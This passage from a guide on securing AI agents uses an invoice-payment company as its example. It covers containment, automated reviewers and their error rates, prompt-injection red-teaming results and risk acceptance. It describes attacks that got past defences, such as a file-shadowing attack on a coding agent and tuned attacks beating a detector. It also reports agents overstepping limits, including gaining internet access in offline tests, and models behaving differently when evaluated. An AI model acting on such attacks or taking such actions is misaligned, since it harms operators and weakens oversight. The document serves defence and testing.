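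Agents on employees' own computers are harder to isolate. NIST warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and has the same broad access. It suggests running these agents in a tightly controlled container too. The agent's own settings should stay outside the container, because an agent that can edit its permissions can grant itself any permission. *PegasusAI Studio* requires approval for changes to these settings for the same reason.

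The agent must not be able to alter its logs either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents in areas with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Other components can do the recording. At the invoice company, the gateway logs each connection, the authorisation server each credential it issues, and the payment service each payment. The reading program can send its own account of events to a collector that accepts new entries but won't change old ones. A hijacked program could still send false entries, so investigators should trust the payment service's log over the program's account.

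### Enforced and advisory controls

OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks and says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the limit would still hold if the model produced the worst possible output. The daily cap, the network allow list and the container would still hold, but an instruction in the prompt or a filter for suspicious emails would not.

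Advisory checks are still useful because fixed rules can't evaluate meaning. The payment service can check that £900 is below £5,000, but a model might detect that the invoice describes a new three-year contract.

An automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions, can be mistaken for an enforced control because the harness stops whatever the reviewer blocks, but a model still decides what to block. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer for coding agents that receives the user's task, the history of the work, the command and a report of the command's effects. The reviewer separately considers whether the action is within scope, whether it touches credentials or security controls, and whether it sets up something to run later. It then returns a decision with a short reason.

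If the reviewer allows the command, the system keeps the command's changes. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than repeat the action in another form. Judging a command by its actual effects works well for files, which software can restore, but not for bank payments, which a company can't send provisionally.

The reviewer is instructed to treat everything it receives as evidence and not to follow any instructions in that material. This is sensible, but prompt injection can override the same kind of instruction in the agent itself.

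### What automated reviewers miss

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines two error rates. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the reviewer approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it stops. A reviewer can get either rate to zero by always blocking or always approving, so a customer learns very little from a supplier that quotes only one.

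gu-log (2026) summarises the rates that Anthropic published in March for auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer. They come from real tool calls, a small set of real overeager actions and a larger set of invented attempts to steal data. The website Hyrax gives auto mode's result on the dangerous commands that Anthropic also showed to human testers. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of the same product on 128 scenarios, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, that varied how specific the request was and how much damage an error could do. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested reviewers from several suppliers on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. *Parallax* (2026) gives false-block rates for a layered filter at two settings.

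| Test | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode on Anthropic's data, from gu-log | 17% of 52 overeager actions, and 5.7% of 1,000 data-theft attempts | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode on planted dangerous commands, from Hyrax | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Auto mode under stress, from BestHub | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| The Jev 1.14 model with detailed rules, from Beno | 1.8% | 4.8% of 252 |
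| *Parallax*, default setting | No figure | None of 50 |
| *Parallax*, maximum security | No figure | 36% of 50 |

The 17% and 81% figures for auto mode measure different things. Anthropic's sample contained only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The stress test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Some actions in that test never reached the reviewing model, which missed 70.3% of those that did. Together, the tests suggest that the reviewer does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous, which is when a company would most want its help.

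Anthropic's figures also show that wrongly blocking fewer calls can mean missing more overeager actions. The first stage of auto mode wrongly flagged 8.5% of real calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. The complete system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real calls but missed 17% of overeager actions. Automated review does have one clear advantage over people, who tire. Hyrax notes that the automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat in long sessions.

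Better rules seem to reduce both kinds of error. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule, all 23 models available for the comparison caught more violations, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. Jev's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while its unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works at Agent Approve and used synthetic data, so a customer should expect less tidy results. But writing a few examples of what the agent may and may not do takes very little effort.

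The invoice company could use a reviewer to flag odd invoices, provided the reviewer can refer a payment to a clerk but can never approve one that the payment service would refuse. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly refer 96 of the year's 24,000 invoices, and checking them would take a clerk 16 hours at ten minutes each. At 4.8%, it would wrongly refer 1,152, which would take 192 hours. These rates come from coding agents, so the company should measure its own before relying on either estimate.

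### Unauthorised action by the agent itself

NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions by an agent that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. Prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction.

Anthropic's internal log of such behaviour includes one agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user hadn't intended.

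More serious cases came from security testing. Anthropic runs most of its cyber security evaluations without an internet connection and tells the model so. In 2026 it discovered that Claude had obtained internet access in some of them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, later found a fourth that its first search had missed, and notified the affected parties. It then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. Anyone who tells an agent it is offline also has to test whether the connection is really closed.

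The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so good test results can't replace enforced limits. Those limits work whatever the agent's reason for exceeding its authority, while defences that track hostile text don't help if no such text prompted the agent. After hours of working in the company's systems, an agent may have more information about them than an outside attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The architect should therefore search for forgotten keys and old accounts before the agent finds them.

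The invoice-reading model has no tools, so it can do little on its own. The company should worry more about the coding agent that its developer uses to maintain the matching code. That agent could weaken a check while trying to fix a bug, and every later payment would go through the weakened check. OpenAI recommends letting a coding agent propose changes but not merge them. At the invoice company, the architect should approve any change to the payment checks, and the coding agent should have no access to the live payment service.

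### NIST's control overlays

Many organisations choose their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a large general catalogue. An overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance, so an overlay for agents would save each company from selecting controls itself.

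NIST hasn't yet published control overlays for AI agents. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The main change that month was the project's name, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

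NIST's separate work on agent identity is also at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper issued in February. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a related series. A company that needs a list of controls now can start with the Five Eyes guidance. Matching each item to SP 800-53 should make an eventual overlay easier to adopt.

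## Testing against attackers who adapt

The invoice company now has a new design, narrow credentials and a £20,000 daily cap, and its threat model describes what each should prevent. Nobody has tried to break them yet. The architect's next job is to have someone attack a copy of the system as a thief would, changing the attack whenever it fails.

### Turning a threat entry into a test

A threat entry already contains most of what the tester needs.

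| Field in the entry | Its use in the test | Example: invoice with a new bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the tester puts the attack | A PDF invoice emailed to a test mailbox |
| Path | The components that have to be running | Reading program, model, matching code, payment service |
| Effect | What counts as harm | Money reaches any account except the supplier's |
| Limiting control | What should stop the attack | The payment service takes the account number from the supplier record |
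| Owner | Who fixes a failure | Developer |
| Trigger for review | When to run the test again | A change to the payment service or its request format |

The copy needs invented suppliers and a pretend bank, so that a successful attack does no real harm. It also needs legitimate tasks. *AgentDojo*, for example, includes an ordinary task in which the user asks the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to Alice, and an injected task to send Alice a link to a suspicious website. At the invoice company, the tester should mix legitimate invoices with the hostile ones and check that the suppliers get paid, because a system that refused every invoice would pass every attack test.

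### Whether the model obeyed and whether harm followed

For each attack, the tester should record separately whether the model did what the attacker wanted and whether the harm occurred. In the invoice system, this means recording whether the model returned the false details the attacker asked for and whether the pretend bank sent money it shouldn't have.

| | Harm completed | No harm |
|---|---|---|
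| **Model obeyed** | The controls failed | The attack fooled the model, and a control stopped it |
| **Model did not obey** | The attack didn't need the model's obedience | The model resisted, and the controls may not have been tried |

The bottom right result is easy to misread, because a model that ignores every hostile email sends no bad requests to the payment service. A company with a robust model could run hundreds of attacks without loss and still not discover that the developer forgot to switch on the daily cap.

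The controls therefore need tests of their own. The tester replaces the model with a program that returns whatever the tester types, making the same pessimistic assumption the architect made when modelling the attacks. A payment of £5,000 should go through, and one of £5,000.01 should wait for a clerk. If two requests arrive together and the daily cap has room for only one, one should wait. A payment to a supplier that a clerk froze a minute earlier should fail. The controls are ordinary software and give the same answer every time, so a few well-chosen cases are convincing, but the simultaneous requests are worth repeating because their timing varies.

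*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code's auto mode, which had resisted all of Trajectory Labs' attacks. Rehberger built a website that looked like a small archive of notebook records, and the user asked Claude to summarise it. The server refused Claude's normal request for the page, so Claude tried a command-line tool and received a ZIP file. Claude unpacked the file, declined to run the program inside, and wrote its own script. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had left a file with the same name as a standard component, so the script loaded his file instead.

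The attack worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample, even though the website contained no instructions for Claude to do anything harmful. A tester who recorded only whether the model followed injected instructions might therefore have counted every run as a successful defence.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Developers often test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

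The main automated attack against prompt injection defences was a search in which a language model suggested variations, a program scored how close each came to working, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders are also models that an attack can fool.

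| Defence | How it works | Success of tuned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can separate instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
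| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two defences had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%.

After a normal run, the MELON defence runs the model again with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, the calls must have come from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. Once the search program had a description of this design, it quickly found a way around it by adding a note to the hostile text that told any system summarising the file to ignore the instructions above. The second run then didn't repeat the hostile tool calls, so MELON raised no alarm.

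The human participants did even better than the search, collectively succeeding on every case in a selected subset where the search succeeded 69% of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a thief may lack, such as plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the detector's confidence score. The underlying models are also more than a year old. All 12 defences try either to stop the model from following malicious instructions or to detect an attack. None limits what a hijacked model can do, so the results are not evidence against limits such as having the payment service look up the bank account itself.

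NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap earlier. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Working with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

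Holding some tasks back matters because the testers might otherwise have found only wording that suited particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, although they weren't designed for them. So a thief may not need to know much about the invoice company's system to attack it.

### The public competition

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. A $40,000 prize pool gave participants a reason to keep trying.

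Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the attacker write one piece of the material the agent would read. Most attacks counted as successful only if they met two conditions. The agent had to take the harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, which a program checked. Its final answer also had to hide what had happened, which a model then scored. The organisers added the second condition because users tend to look only at the final answer.

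Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once in all 37 of the main scenarios against Gemini, and in 13 of them against Opus.

The headline rates count only attacks that both did harm and concealed it. About 16% of attempts on Gemini produced the harmful action, and a little over half of those also concealed it, which gives the headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus, the same arithmetic suggests that about 2% of attempts did harm, four times the headline rate. A company whose agent works without supervision should use the higher figures, because a payment to a thief does harm even if the agent discloses it afterwards.

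More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the sharp differences between models as useful to anyone choosing one. It also reports that attacks that beat the stronger models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but attacks that beat the weaker models rarely worked on the stronger ones. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. One family of attacks, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

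Attackers also succeeded against each model at a fairly steady rate. That rate should have fallen during the competition if they had been using up a short list of weaknesses.

Better attackers or more time could have produced higher rates, as later tests on newer models did, so the organisers go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. Their reason is that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They also rightly warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

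### How much better models are in late 2026

Developers vary widely in how much they publish about these tests. When VentureBeat compared four of them in mid-2026, Anthropic had reported injection tests for four kinds of agent and shown how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score, from known attacks on one kind of agent. Google had published no injection results with its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had used AgentDojo. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes injection tests that Gray Swan, an outside tester, ran on a model whose weights anyone can download. So the practice is spreading, but most of the detailed figures are about Claude.

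Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, reports five sets of results for that model. The safeguards in the last column are detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, the safeguards also include auto mode's check on the agent's actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Selected attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 0.1% in one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | No figure |
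| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None in 110 scenarios |

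A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures to a customer. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in the first row looks best beside other companies' models. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of those models, succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. However, Anthropic reports this benchmark only for models that the attackers had not targeted, since targeted models do worse on attacks tailored to them. The 1.0% therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks that people wrote for other models.

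The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and differ only in the attacker. The stronger attacker had an even larger effect on Claude Opus 5, raising the success rate from 2.7% to 90.9% of attempts. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistic, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. Most thieves couldn't practise on the invoice company's exact system, but they could build a similar one, as Khan did with Cline's project. A program that reads invoices and returns a few fields is easier to imitate than most.

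The coding results come from two models, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers flags a request as related to hacking. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through it rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This may make Fable 5.1 look more secure than it is, because the classifier may have diverted the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. Customers get both models, so the combined result is the one that applies to them.

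There has still been progress. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 tries, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Seven months later, the figures for Fable 5.1 were 0.07% and 2 cases in 14, or about 14%, though the attacks may not have been identical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests least often, so the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of misuse.

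*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. This may matter more to the invoice company, which would probably choose a cheap model to copy six fields from an invoice.

Known attacks now rarely work on the best models, but attacks tuned to the target system can still work more than half the time, at least in coding. None of these results would justify giving the payment tool back to the model that reads invoices.

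### Why one success rate misleads

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because anyone who can email the invoice company can send it a hundred emails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

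Repeating an attack helps less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest, because some targets give way easily and others hardly ever. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time (1 − 0.953^10), which is close to the measured figure. The same calculation gives over 99% for a hundred attempts, but the measured figure was only 63%.

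CAISI found the same pattern when it tried five injected tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have reached almost 100% if the attempts had been independent with equal odds of success. That average gives equal weight to all five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The invoice company's results should list a leaked payment reference and a stolen £5,000 separately.

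The attacker's knowledge also affects the attack success rate, which rose from 76% to 95% against MELON when the search program had MELON's design. It is sensible to test against an attacker who knows the prompt and the controls but has none of the passwords, because a supplier, a former employee or a patient stranger could work out much of the design.

Attack success can also depend on the agent's tools. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. A single attempt through a computer's screen succeeded against the same model 17.8% of the time. A customer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a desktop.

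Each published rate should therefore come with the model version, the tools, the safeguards, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts. If a supplier can't provide these, the rate isn't much use to a risk owner.

### What 150 failed attacks can show

Suppose the tester sends 150 different invoices containing injected instructions through the complete copy of the system, and none leads to a wrong payment. Recording the success rate as zero would be wrong, because an attack that works one time in a thousand would usually produce the same result.

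The tester can instead calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. Let p be the chance that one such attack succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean run becomes less likely. The usual convention is to stop at the value of p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

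Solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. With 150 tests, the exact formula gives 1.98% and the approximation gives 2%.

The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2% of such attacks would succeed. If the true rate were higher, 150 tests would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Lowering this bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no successes, and a single success in the original 150 would have raised it to about 3.1%.

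The 2% covers only attacks like those tested. The calculation is valid only if the 150 invoices are a fair sample of what attackers will send, and testers cannot sample attacks that nobody has thought of. Trajectory Labs saw no successes in 720 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but Rehberger then succeeded more than half the time with a different kind of attack. The 2% also does not cover the electrician who overstates his hours, because his invoice contains no injected instruction.

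The tests must also be independent. If the tester writes 15 invoices and sends each one ten times, the repeats may add very little to the first 15 results. In the worst case, every invoice gives the same result each time, so the 150 runs count as only 15 tests and the bound is 18%. Varying the supplier, the wording, the file type and the attacker's aim is better than repeating a few invoices.

If an attack succeeds and the developer fixes the fault, the count should restart at zero. Otherwise the tester could reach 150 failed invoice attacks by adding up results from different versions of the system, without ever running 150 against the finished one.

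### How testing goes wrong

Teams like fixed attack lists because they take little effort to run and give comparable results from month to month. A list is a reasonable way to notice that something has got worse, but it can't show that the system is secure, because the developer may have trained the model on those attacks and a thief will change the wording. The invoice company should keep its list and also give a skilled person several days to invent new attacks, with full knowledge of the design and the results of every attempt. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the designers of a defence attack it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. The company's developer should do this before an outside tester starts.

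Some teams test only the model, by pasting hostile text into a chat window and checking whether the model rejects it. This leaves out the software that extracts text from a PDF, which may pick up pale writing that a person would not notice. It also leaves out everything that happens after the model replies. Testing the model alone would have missed the harm in EchoLeak, where the employee's browser sent the data out by loading an image, and at Cline, where the damage came through a shared cache.

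Test settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that Claude had been able to reason before answering in some runs labelled "without thinking", because a default in Anthropic's software had changed. The tester should log the settings and the name of the model that answered, which may differ from the model requested. In the earlier of Anthropic's two coding tests, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1.

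The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may also change their behaviour when tested. When Anthropic examined Fable 5.1's internal activity, it found signs that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes advice to NIST to develop ways to handle this problem in agents. Nobody has measured how much it lowers published injection rates, but an AgentDojo attack that promotes a website called "secure-systems-252" looks more like a test than a real attack. To make its tests more realistic, the invoice company can base them on last year's real invoices, with the names changed, and mix them into a normal day's post. The payment service's limits don't have this problem, because ordinary software treats a test request the same as a real one.

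Finally, a test result applies only to the model that was tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. A company that tested in September and accepted the upgrade in November was then running a model it had never attacked. An upgrade may not resist new attacks as well as old ones, even though newer models are often better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than the version before it, but it was less resistant to new ones that CAISI wrote. Where the provider allows it, the company should stay on the version it tested until it has run both the old attacks and a fresh round against the new version.

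## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

Even if all 150 test attacks on the invoice system fail, up to about 2% of similar attacks might still succeed, and a thief needs only one to work. The finance director has to decide whether the company can accept that risk before the system pays anyone.

### Four responses to a risk

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) sorts responses to a risk into avoidance, limiting, transference and acceptance. Security teams usually call them avoid, reduce, transfer and accept, and a company can use several on the same risk.

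| Response | Meaning | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Give up the activity that creates the risk | Clerks type in the invoice details, so no model reads strangers' email |
| Reduce | Make the harm smaller or less likely | The payment service enforces a £20,000 daily cap |
| Transfer | Have someone else bear part of the loss | An insurer pays for some thefts |
| Accept | Knowingly carry the risk without doing more about it | The finance director signs for overstated hours on small repair jobs |

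Developers can often fix an ordinary software flaw, but David C warns that no product can fix prompt injection. Somebody therefore has to accept the remaining risk or do without the language model, and doing without it remains a serious option even after months of design work.

The company carries some of this risk from the day it switches the system on. If nobody signs to accept the risk, whoever switched the system on has in effect accepted it. A clerk who pays invoices by hand judges about 100 times a day whether a payment looks safe enough. The system removes most of those judgements, so somebody has to make one decision in advance that covers 24,000 invoices a year.

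According to Turner, the NCSC wants extra safeguards wherever the consequences of failure would exceed an organisation's risk tolerance. The organisation therefore has to state its tolerance first, which the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes as the hardest part of the work. The toolkit's sample levels run from "averse" to "eager". At the middle level, "cautious", a project may risk a little financial loss for some possible benefit. That wording is too vague to test a payment service against, so the finance director should set a maximum loss, such as £20,000 in a day.

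### How NIST and ISO/IEC handle acceptance

A US federal agency may not put a system into operation until a senior manager, the authorizing official, has accepted its risk. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37) sets out the procedure. The system's owner assembles a package of security and privacy plans, assessors' reports and a schedule for correcting known weaknesses. The official weighs the risk against the agency's needs and tolerance for risk, and must consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency. An approval comes with terms and conditions and normally an expiry date. If the official accepts a weakness, it stays in the assessors' report and the agency monitors the risk for changes.

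The official can't delegate the decision to accept the risk. NIST (2021) explains that a representative may do everything else for the official, and that the system's owner may not be the official because of the conflict of interest. The official also needs a stake in the outcome. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, which reproduces the control from NIST's catalogue, describes authorizing officials as people who oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the business function it supports, and the finance director does both.

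For an agent, the package would have to identify the exact model, prompt, tool descriptions and payment limits that the testers used, because a provider can change the model without touching the company's code. The assessors might normally mark a control as satisfactory, but here they would also have to report how often attacks succeeded, how many were attempted and what the attacker knew. NIST lets an agency drop the authorization's expiry date if its monitoring is good enough to support reviewing the decision continuously. An agent's owner should keep the date at least until the monitoring has caught a bad payment that a tester planted.

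ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 27001, is an international standard for organisations of any size. Each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must write down its criteria for accepting risks, name an owner for each risk, and assess the consequences and the "realistic likelihood". It must then choose its controls and obtain the owners' acceptance of the remaining risk. It must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur.

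The likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate realistically because it depends on what attackers decide to do. The acceptance criteria for an agent should therefore limit the acceptable harm, however unlikely the attack seems. The company also has to decide in advance that rewriting a prompt or tool description counts as a significant change, because these edits can look minor.

ISO/IEC 27001 also requires repeated assessments to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", which is hard to achieve with injection tests because the results depend so much on the attacker. A company that changes its testers between assessments should also rerun some of the old attacks, so that it can tell whether a worse result comes from a weaker system or more skilled attackers.

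### Calculating the expected loss

Suppose that thieves send the company 20 malicious invoices a year, and that each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, or two every five years. All 20 fail with probability 0.98^20, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

If a successful thief could take the whole £400,000, the expected loss would be 0.4 × £400,000 = £160,000 a year. With the £20,000 cap, and if someone discovers the fraud within a day, it falls to 0.4 × £20,000 = £8,000 a year. This is an average over many years. The company would lose nothing in about two years out of three and £20,000 in most of the others.

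Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. The first is a success rate of 2%, when the tests showed that the rate is probably lower. The second is a loss of £20,000 per successful email. In the new design, one email leads to at most one automatic payment, of up to £5,000, to an account already in the supplier records. A thief would need several successful emails, and control of a supplier's record, to take £20,000. If each success cost £5,000, the expected loss would be £2,000.

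It is optimistic to assume that the company would discover a theft within a day. Logs that look legitimate can delay discovery, as in the procurement example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. If the fraud lasted five working days, a thief could take £100,000 and the expected loss would rise to £40,000. After 20 days the account would be empty, and the expected loss would be back at £160,000. The cap gives the company time to notice a theft, so it helps only if someone is checking for one.

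A thief who stole a little each day would be harder to catch than one who used up the daily cap. Ordinary payments average £15,000 a day, so using up the cap would send most of the day's genuine payments to a clerk for approval, and the clerk would probably ask why. A thief who took £5,000 a day would fit into the gap between ordinary payments and the cap, and would cost the company £100,000 over twenty working days.

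The finance director can compare these losses with the benefit. If 5% of invoices go to a clerk, the system saves about 1,000 hours a year, worth £20,000 at £20 an hour. An expected loss of £8,000 is less than that saving, before counting the cost of running the system. If a thief took £20,000 every working day and frauds lasted two and a half days on average, the expected loss would equal the saving.

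### When a thief reuses an attack that worked

A thief who receives the money knows that the text worked and will send it again. The calculation leaves this out because it treats the 20 invoices as independent, each with the same 2% chance.

Suppose a thief tries a new text in each invoice until one works, then sends only that text, which works every time. The chance that the thief has found a working text by invoice number k is 1 − 0.98^k. Adding up these chances for all 20 invoices gives the expected number of successes:

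(1 − 0.98^1) + (1 − 0.98^2) + … + (1 − 0.98^20) ≈ 3.7

That is more than nine times the original 0.4, although the chance of at least one success is still 33%.

A thief could also practise on a copy of the system before sending anything. In Anthropic's coding tests, tuned attacks sometimes succeeded more than 50% of the time, so 50% is a reasonable success rate to assume in a stress test.

| Assumption | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected yearly loss at £20,000 each |
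|---|---|---|---|
| Each invoice is a separate 2% gamble | 0.4 | 33% | £8,000 |
| The thief reuses a text that worked | 3.7 | 33% | £74,000 |
| The thief has practised and succeeds half the time | 10 | Almost 100% | £200,000 |
| The thief reuses a text, but the company stops automatic payments after the first success | 0.33 | 33% | £6,600 |
| The thief has practised, but the company stops automatic payments after the first success | 1 | Almost 100% | £20,000 |

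The company should therefore suspend all automatic payments after the first wrong one until the architect knows how it happened. With this rule, even the practised thief costs the company about £20,000, if someone notices the first theft within a day.

Thieves can also share a text that works. If a criminal group sold one for use against invoice systems, the company could receive a year's worth of malicious invoices in a morning.

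### What a risk score hides

Many organisations would turn these figures into a score. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A 33% chance is "possible", which scores 3. A £400,000 loss is "major" and scores 4, while a £20,000 loss is "minor" and scores 2. The risk therefore scores 12 without the cap and 6 with it.

The cap cut the expected loss to a twentieth, but it only halved the score. The score also doesn't account for a thief who reuses a text that works, because reuse doesn't change the chance of at least one success. A finance director who saw only a score of 6 couldn't tell a loss of £8,000 from one of £74,000.

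The loss bands don't suit this company either, because they come from guidance for government. A department might recover from losing £400,000, but that is all the money in the invoice company's account. The company should write its own bands and score the likelihood of a successful injection as 5 wherever the resulting action is hard to reverse, which matches how it sorted the agent's actions earlier. It should also put the maximum completed effect, in pounds, next to every score. More usefully, the toolkit describes a clear plan for responding when a risk occurs as an important and often overlooked option. The rule about suspending payments is one such plan.

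### Losses that remain when payee accounts are fixed

The payment service now takes every account number from the supplier records, so a malicious invoice can't redirect a payment by itself. Other losses are still possible, and the company wouldn't bear all of them.

| Loss | How it happens | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | A genuine supplier overstates the hours worked | The company |
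| Redirected payments | Someone persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details | The company, and the supplier until it is paid |
| Late payment | False invoices fill the clerk's queue, and genuine referrals wait behind them | Suppliers |
| Disclosure | The optional agent that writes notes for the clerk leaks supplier records | Suppliers, especially sole traders |

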